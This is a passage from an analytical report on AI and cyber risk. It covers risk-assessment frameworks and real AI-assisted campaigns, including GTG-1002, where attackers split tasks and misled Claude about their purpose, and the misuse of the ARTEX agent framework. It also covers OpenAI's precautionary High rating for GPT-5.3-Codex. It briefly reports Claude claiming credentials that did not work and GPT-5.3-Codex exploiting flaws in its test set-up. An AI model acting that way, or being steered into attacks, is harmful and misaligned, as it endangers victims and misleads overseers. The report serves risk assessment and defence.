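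In another comparison from 2026, elite teams rather than novices appeared to benefit most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. The teams that used agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores, so the contest is weaker evidence than RAND's trial on whether AI caused the difference. It still casts doubt on the idea that novices always gain most. There is no known randomised trial of hacking uplift with the leading models of late 2026.

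### Why a high score may not mean a high risk

Two researchers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had already argued that ability tests were a poor guide to risk. The argument of Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk depends on what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad the consequences would be.
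2. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong. Its score is also partial evidence of how often it would happen, since attackers prefer reliable tools.
3. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection.
4. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new people it enables to attack.
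5. Benchmarks measure neither adoption nor consequences, so a high score alone cannot establish a high risk.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main historical example was phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent messages cheaply. One industry count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web domains closed, which suggests that writing the messages had not been the main constraint. They also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes may measure the wrong skill.

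*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the number in the same quarter of 2020. That comparison begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how much AI contributed to the increase.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their argument to chatbots as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 realistic technical requests and gave them to three models. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, but their accuracy was 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 52% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because they judged that this kind of help sped up known techniques but did not allow attacks on a much larger scale or let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

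The general argument still holds. Solving a hardened range, even in every run, doesn't establish how many criminals would use a model or what they would do with it. But the judgments about the models of the time are out of date. RAND's follow-up makes two of the four reasons for adoption, low cost and little need for expertise, look much stronger. Agents can also work on many targets at once, which removes much of the limit on scale. The case that AI helps attackers avoid detection is weaker, since GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on Irregular's tests of that skill.

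The pace of change also strengthens an objection that Lukošiūtė and Swanda discussed. Critics might say nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. The two researchers replied that limited resources still force people to set priorities, but even a careful risk assessment can quickly become outdated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber task length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

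Lukošiūtė and Swanda had named several developments that would raise their concern, including the arrival of agents that attackers could use without the "immense skill" then needed to build the supporting software. Claude Code is such an agent, so by their reasoning the risk should now be higher than moderate, at least for poorly defended targets.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of it. On this view, an ability test is useful if defenders can learn from it which of those stages are becoming much less demanding.

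The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of other attacks. They chose seven common patterns that could do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing;
- malware, such as programs that encrypt a victim's files for ransom;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic;
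- interception of communications between two parties;
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's connection to its database;
- zero-day attacks; and
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

The records help testers check their assumptions about what attackers do, but they are biased because they include only attempts that Google could see. Much of the evidence came from known state-backed groups using Google's Gemini models. Attackers who used other companies' models or avoided detection may behave differently.

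To find the expensive stages, ten security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of industrial equipment and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. For each stage, they estimated how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and any other costs. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of the total resources.

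Preparing the malicious tools (weaponisation) was a bottleneck in nine cases and took 36% of resources on average. Gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. Installing the tools on the victim's systems took only 3%.

These shares limit how much AI can save at any one stage. If weaponisation became free and nothing else changed, an average attack would cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would cover about 1.6 times as many attacks. Free installation would allow only 3% more attacks. If weaponisation and reconnaissance were both free, the budget would cover about 2.2 times as many. For costs to collapse, AI would need to do most of the chain, as the agents in AISI's tests did. But these figures come from experts who already had the necessary skills. A beginner may be unable to complete a stage at any price, so a model that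 can do it could make an attack possible, not just cheaper.

The researchers then selected 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of tasks that involved avoiding discovery and 6% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, judged that models at the time were unlikely by themselves to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

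Those scores are now out of date because the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, while the agents on Zero Energy worked for many hours. The method remains more useful than the scores because the stages of an attack change more slowly than the models do. Its weakest step is the last one, which uses a solve rate to estimate how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. A model that solves 40% of tasks might save an attacker a great deal of time, or very little if checking for its mistakes takes as long as doing the work.

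### A worked model of harm

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together:

harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each stage once it has reached that stage. In an example with invented figures, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $200,000. They break in on 80% of attempts, gain control of the network in 10% of those break-ins, and steal what they want in 50% of the cases where they gain control. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.04 × $200,000 = $8 million a year.

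| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.04 | $200,000 | $8 million | – |
| Gaining control rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.20 | $200,000 | $40 million | × 5 |
| Breaking in rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.0475 | $200,000 | $9.5 million | × 1.19 |
| Attempts cost a tenth as much | 10,000 | 0.04 | $200,000 | $80 million | × 10 |
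| Cheaper attempts, smaller victims | 10,000 | 0.04 | $60,000 | $24 million | × 3 |
| Cheaper attempts, and gaining control rises to 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.20 | $200,000 | $400 million | × 50 |

Raising the chance of success at one stage multiplies harm by the new chance divided by the old one, whatever the chances at the other stages. Attackers already break in four times in five, so perfect success at that stage would multiply harm by only 1.25. Perfect success at gaining control, the bottleneck, would multiply harm by ten, because attackers now manage it only one time in ten. Reporting only the average score across the three stages would hide this difference.

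Cheaper attempts can matter more than either improvement, even if the model is no better at attacking than a person. The table assumes that attackers spend everything they save on more attempts, but they could run out of suitable targets or of people to collect ransoms. They might also move on to smaller victims, because cheaper attempts lower the amount they need to gain from each success to break even. With a 4% chance of success, that amount is $25,000 if each attempt costs $1,000, and $2,500 if each costs $100.

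Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes this as the end of "attacker scarcity". A company with 50 employees may be safe from expert attackers today only because those attackers have richer targets, and it loses that protection when an expert-level attempt becomes cheap. Irregular sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports the general point. A release decision based only on a model's success rate could therefore miss a large part of the harm.

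Multiplying success rates from separate tests gives the wrong answer if the stages are not independent. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. In separate tests of two stages, an attacker succeeds at each stage 90% of the time against the weak companies and 10% against the strong ones. The average is 50% at each stage, which suggests that a quarter of attacks succeed. The true figure is (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 41%, because companies that fail to stop the attacker at one stage usually fail at the other too.

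Testing steps separately can also overstate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker might succeed half the time at moving through a network when the test starts inside it, but only a fifth of the time after a break-in has alerted the security team. If the chance of breaking in is 50%, the chance of completing both steps is 10%, rather than the 25% that separate tests suggest. Cyber ranges avoid this problem by measuring the whole attack, though only on the network tested.

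Attempts can also depend on each other. If all 1,000 attempts in the example use the same flaw, a patch might stop every attempt in 24 years out of 25, and every attempt might succeed in the remaining year. The average is still $8 million a year, but the bad year costs $200 million. A government therefore learns little from expected harm alone about the rare disasters that capability thresholds are supposed to prevent.

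Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a much fuller version of this calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. Because the chance of success at one stage of an attack can depend on other stages, they asked for the chance of success at each stage assuming that the previous stage had succeeded and that the AI model had a particular benchmark score.

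In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the estimated harm above a baseline without AI. The size of the increase is much less certain. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the others, the researchers used a language model to imitate experts, and one human specialist checked its answers. The researchers also used the model on the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times larger than the model's.

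The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about the chance of success at each stage. This is a serious problem because ability tests provide little evidence about those quantities. The scenarios also compare a world where every attacker uses AI without safeguards to one with no useful AI. That is a much larger change than releasing one more model when attackers may already have similar ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right. Their risk model is more useful for finding which disagreement affects the result most.

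### Turning estimates into a risk threshold

A risk-based threshold would need a way to update such estimates as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each state a variable can take. In their phishing example, the probability that an employee opens a malicious message depends on how well an AI system writes and how well the company filters its email, so arrows lead from those two variables to that one.

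To build the network, researchers break a threshold into variables they can estimate or measure. Experts supply the starting probabilities and say how confident they are. The researchers convert that confidence into a number of imaginary observations, which they can combine with results from real tests.

In an invented example, experts think that employees open 20% of AI-written phishing messages, and researchers give this opinion the weight of 50 observations. It then counts as 10 messages opened out of 50. In a new test, employees open 40 out of 100. The combined estimate is (10 + 40) ÷ (50 + 100), or 33%. If the researchers instead gave the opinion the weight of 400 observations, the estimate would be (80 + 40) ÷ (400 + 100), or 24%. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards above 30% would have to introduce them with the first weight but not the second, even though the test result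 was the same.

A full network would use the new estimate to update a final variable, the overall level of risk, which might be low, medium, high or intolerable. A developer or regulator could commit in advance to restrict a model if the probability of "intolerable" passed a set figure. This would improve on a yes-or-no threshold because it would show how close a model was to being restricted and which variable had raised the probability. The network could also show which defence would reduce the risk most.

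Jackson and colleagues do not calculate such a risk for any real model, and their network is only an illustration. They acknowledge that there is not yet a standard method for turning test results into the probabilities the network needs. Data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, and reports from security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. Someone would have to revise both the network's structure and its numbers whenever attackers changed their methods. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose favourable experts or weight their opinions heavily, so outsiders would need to see the assumptions.

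The network does not determine how much risk is tolerable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society. Its predictions also cannot be checked against past intolerable AI-enabled attacks, because none have been recorded. Jackson and colleagues instead suggest testing whether a network given only the information available beforehand would have predicted the AI-assisted campaigns already on record.

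## What attackers have done with AI

In the best-known AI-assisted campaign, a group of hackers that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025. By late 2026, the FBI and the NCSC were also reporting attacks with AI tools that anyone could download. These reports show that attackers have used AI in real break-ins, but they are a poor measure of how much harm AI has added. They also leave out breaches by models during testing, which involved no malicious user.

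### GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, and they misled the model about the purpose of the work.

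Humans chose the targets and decided when to move from gathering information to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That estimate measures how much of the work Claude did, not how independently it acted. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a human spent five to twenty minutes on the final approval. The human's share of the time was at most about 14% in both, but the attackers had arranged for the work to wait for that approval. Anthropic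 based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second, faster than any person could write them. But the pace doesn't show how much of the planning came from Claude and how much from the attackers' own software, which tracked each attack and moved it from stage to stage.

The group had limited success. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins without giving an exact number. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. About a year later, two OpenAI models completed Zero Energy with nobody checking their work, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

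Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* cover the dispute over how independently Claude worked. DigitPatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes the security specialist Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other investigators find the same attackers. He also expected existing defences to detect the open-source tools the group used.

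The lack of indicators is a serious problem because outsiders could not check the number of victims or the link to China, and Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the group. Beaumont's point about existing defences is a good reason to doubt that the campaign changed much for defenders, but a weaker reason to doubt Claude's role, since an attack can use ordinary tools and still be mostly automated.

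### Anthropic's later records

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by Anthropic staff, covers 832 Claude accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% were used to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, were used to move between machines inside a victim's network, a stage that GTG-1002 had largely automated.

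Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact rather than multiplying them, so an account can score highly even if it never harmed anyone. The researchers chose this method to help defenders notice dangerous behaviour early, and they warn that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

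The rise could also come partly from how accounts were chosen, since the sample includes only those with enough detail to classify. Suppose a hypothetical sample has 200 accounts with at least medium risk and 400 with low risk from the first half of the year, so the more serious ones make up a third. If the second half adds another 200 serious accounts but only 157 low-risk ones, the share rises to 56% with no increase in serious attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also found more requests for work inside victims' networks and fewer for building malware, which suggests that at least some of the change was real.

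Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more damaging cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-linked espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI at every stage, took mail records from at least eight organisations, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of that work. This time Anthropic named the Russian-linked group's malware, which gives other investigators something to check.

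Anthropic says that these cases are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may not have needed the stronger models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

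### Automated attack tools in late 2026

In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about attacks that used ARTEX, free software that a developer had released in July for authorised security testing. Phillips (2026) reports in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and had sometimes gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

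ARTEX turns a goal written in plain language into commands that AI agents carry out. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' own installations.

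iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) collects what investigators have found about four sets of attacks involving the tool.

| Attacks | Targets | Known result | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, a supplier of backup software | Attempted access to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 compromised, according to the security company Huntress | Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state |
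| South Korean banks | Three large banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | A Chinese-speaking attacker who also used Claude Code |
| Other South Korean attacks | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen | Seven suspects, whom police arrested |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised | A Chinese espionage group, according to the security company CrowdStrike |

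Several accounts exaggerate what the attackers achieved. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the FBI mentioned only attempted sign-ins in its 17 November statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). If Huntress's 162 was close to the full number, about 7% of the attempts succeeded. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives about 140 breaches instead of at least nine. That would make the success rate up to 70% instead of about 5%, which would greatly change the results of a risk model.

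The evidence that these attackers used AI is fairly good, because the FBI could draw on an analysis of ARTEX installations under their control. The evidence about who they were is often weaker. Phillips quotes CrowdStrike's "moderate confidence" that whoever attacked the South Korean banks was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money. CrowdStrike based this on the attacker's Chinese-language prompts and use of a Chinese-made tool. The prompts are reasonable evidence of the attacker's language, but the tool is not, since anyone could download it.

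### The British figures

The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, covers the year to the end of August. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026), the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* adds that most successful attacks still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak login details or deception.

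The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns* (2025) reports that the NCSC supported 429 cases in the previous year and classed 204 as nationally significant. If the agency classified cases the same way in both years, serious incidents fell by 61% while AI models were becoming much better at hacking. This counts against the idea that better models had already brought a large rise in serious attacks on Britain by August 2026. AI may still have caused harm, because serious attacks might have fallen further without it.

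By contrast, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. A separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, the agency thinks it highly likely that by then a ransomware attack on essential British services will involve AI-powered malware, and that Russia and China will use AI more routinely. The NCSC bases such judgments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can compare the forecasts with later events but cannot examine all the evidence behind them.

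IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, just after the review period ended. Some of these attacks interrupted services or compromised systems. The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In a risk model, that means more attempts.

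According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro doesn't give the counts, so the November total could be seven or 700. The FBI published its alert that month and the NCSC published guidance on recognising such attacks, so victims may also have become more likely to identify and report them.

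The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits, came in the same month. The department detected it on 26 November and took services offline. It describes the attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access and says it has no evidence that anyone compromised personal information (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and the department did not mention AI.

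Two days after that statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the DWP attack. IBTimes UK noted that the government had not identified the tools and that his remark was not a finished forensic finding, but ITPro called the incident a "major AI-fuelled attack". Burnham may have had information that investigators could not yet publish, but AI involvement remains an official suspicion until they release some of it.

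The evidence of AI use is weaker still for attacks that damaged refrigeration in French supermarkets in October. Freedom Bunker's sensational *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used a Chinese AI model, but notes that he offered no evidence. Chinese state media denied the claim. Eastern Eye reports that the NCSC cited such incidents as a warning about the security of connected equipment, which is a concern whether or not the attackers used AI.

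### Why the records mislead in both directions

A developer can see misuse only of its own models. If attackers switch to other developers' models, it may record less misuse even as total attacks increase. Suppose AI-assisted attacks double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, but the share using one developer's models drops from 40% to 10%. That developer would see its cases fall from 400 to 200.

Open-weight models make this problem worse because attackers can run them on their own computers and leave no records with a provider. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained such models for their own needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that attackers also buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers, so even a provider's own records can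 point to the wrong person. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon discovered a campaign in which attackers stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for searches for more keys. To a provider, this activity would at first appear to come from the keys' rightful owners.

Victims can usually see what an attacker did to their systems, but not whether AI chose each step. A fast series of attempts might come from an AI agent or an ordinary script, so without direct evidence a victim may miss AI involvement or wrongly assume it. Investigators sometimes find such evidence. According to ITPro's account of the annual review, Ukrainian authorities identified malware, linked to a Russian group, that used a language model to generate its commands.

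Publicity can make reports of AI-assisted attacks surge even when the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks every month, victims recognise AI in 2% of them, and they report a tenth of those they recognise. The authorities receive two reports. If publicity raises recognition to 6% and reporting to a fifth, they receive 12, a sixfold rise. Both totals are far below 1,000, so reports can also badly understate the problem.

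Counts of attack software have a similar weakness. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November, and the FBI thought the full number was probably much higher. But these tools also have lawful uses, so the number of installations doesn't measure the number of attackers.

### Whether harm has followed capability

Misuse has followed improvements in the models, but the public evidence doesn't yet show a matching rise in serious harm. In its post on GTG-1002, Anthropic said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected attackers to use these capabilities, but was struck by how quickly they did so on a large scale.

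In the first publicly known case, in September 2025, a well-resourced group was using custom software to automate most of an attack. By July 2026, about ten months later, anyone could download ARTEX, a free tool that takes the same approach, and malicious users had adopted it by August. Both intervals depend on when somebody noticed the activity, and two intervals are too few to support a forecast.

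None of the attacks described here is known to have involved a model breaking into a hardened network without human help, as the Astra models did in AISI's tests. Attackers may need more time to obtain and use that ability, or safeguards may be stopping them. They may also have little reason to attack hardened networks while so many easier targets remain. The NCSC found that recent attackers used simple weaknesses, which supports this last explanation. If that explanation is right, the cost of carrying out a successful attack on a poorly defended company is a better guide to near-term harm than a model's score on the hardest range.

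Researchers could measure the delay directly by recording the hardest thing a model did in each confirmed attack, then finding when a model first did something comparable in a test. The average would make the usual delay look too short unless they corrected for recent models. For a model released in September 2026, any delay observed by December could be at most three months, because longer ones would not have had time to occur.

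Several other figures would help to show whether AI was increasing harm:

- the number of AI-assisted attempts each month against a fixed set of decoy systems, which would not depend on victims' reports;
- the share of investigated break-ins with direct evidence of AI use, along with the number of cases that investigators examined;
- the success rate and financial loss for attacks with AI and for similar attacks without it; and
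- the model that the attackers used, and whether they reached it through its developer, a reseller or a downloaded copy.

Amazon has some early data for the first measure from its decoys, which recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, but one month of data cannot show a trend. Success rates and losses matter most for release decisions, because a small rise in successful attacks on hospitals could do far more damage than a large rise in failed attempts.

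### How developers have changed their safeguards

Threat reports can help developers improve safeguards even if they cannot measure total harm. After GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The campaign had shown that harmful work could look harmless when a classifier checked each request separately, so the company needed to look for patterns across many requests.

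The study of banned accounts led Anthropic to make more specific changes. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as its 30. Anthropic therefore began developing ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack by themselves. On its most capable models, it now immediately blocks some requests, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. It uses a trusted-access programme for work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

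These measures can make it harder to carry out attacks with Anthropic's own models, but they cannot stop people from using someone else's. They also depend on noticing misuse quickly. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. The developer of ARTEX had even less control. Freedom Bunker reports that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made more than 12,000 copies of the software there by the time the developer removed it on 8 October.

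## The precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, and for the first time applied the safeguards that its framework requires at the High threshold for cyber. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no "definitive evidence" of High capability but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", as if OpenAI had established that the model was that capable.

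### The evidence for a High rating

OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a "canary threshold". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

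| Test | Skill it stands for | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in real web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's own cyber range | Whole attacks | 53% (8 of 15 scenarios) | 80% (12 of 15 scenarios) |

The capture-the-flag scores, which show a ten-point gain, come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). But OpenAI wrote in the system card that the new model only matched its predecessor on these challenges. The two documents may use different settings or scoring methods.

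OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex's gain over GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 90%, therefore amounts to about three attempts, a difference chance could easily produce. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test of consistency. If GPT-5.2-Codex failed that test, GPT-5.3-Codex did only slightly better on it.

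The cyber range provides the best evidence of a real advance. In one scenario, the model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its weakness and take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key details. However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass 81% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete a scenario reliably. It failed three scenarios, including one that required it to avoid detection software. In two scenarios it also exploited mistakes in the test set-up, which OpenAI then fixed.

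Outside tests produced mixed results. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages under realistic constraints. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new flaws in real software, and observed that it was still making progress after tens of hours.

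### Why OpenAI did not wait for proof

OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because the evidence did not show that the model was below the threshold. A developer could instead wait until evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. The two rules give the same answer for a model that is obviously weak or strong, but they can differ for a model in between, such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's reasoning was roughly this:

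1. A High model needs all three skills.
2. A model that fails the test for any one of them is therefore not High.
3. A model that passes all three tests might be High, or might only be good at the tests. OpenAI's range had no defences that represented a hardened target, and fewer distractions than a real network.
4. OpenAI should treat such a model as High until it knows more.

The first step relies on attacks that people carried out in the past, but a model that is cheap to run many times may not need to be consistent. In the second step, OpenAI may have ruled out GPT-5.2-Codex too early, because failed tests don't set an upper bound on a model's ability.

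The case for caution also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is High, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the additional harm if a High model lacks them. Safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million in lost work and sales, and releasing a High model without safeguards would lead to $190 million of harm. A developer should then apply them if there is more than a 5% chance that the model is High. If the safeguards would prevent only half of that harm, or $95 million, the threshold rises to 9.5%. This invented example shows why a developer can reasonably treat a model as High while believing that it probably isn't.

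Wrongly rating a model High mostly hurts people doing legitimate security work, who face refusals, identity checks and weaker answers. OpenAI can quickly relax its controls, but it can't undo an attack that happened because those controls kept a company's security team from finding the flaw first. Repeated precautionary ratings could also make people take High ratings less seriously. If the safeguards work reasonably well, rating a model too low is the worse mistake, because it gives attackers a capable tool with fewer checks, and the developer may learn of the mistake only from the victims.

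OpenAI did not say what result would reverse the rating. Repeated failures against ordinary company networks with people defending them, even after strong elicitation, would be useful evidence. OpenAI would also need evidence that the model could not automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, because that is a separate route to High, and CAISI's findings already suggest that it can. A low rate of misuse after release would be weak evidence because the safeguards might explain it. The later failure of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy does not settle the matter either, because a model needs to succeed only against "reasonably hardened targets" to be High.

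OpenAI extended the precaution to its next models. A month later it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), making it the first general-purpose model with these cyber safeguards. Once a developer is selling a stronger model, it has little reason to study whether the old one deserved its rating.

### Safeguards and the first trusted access programme

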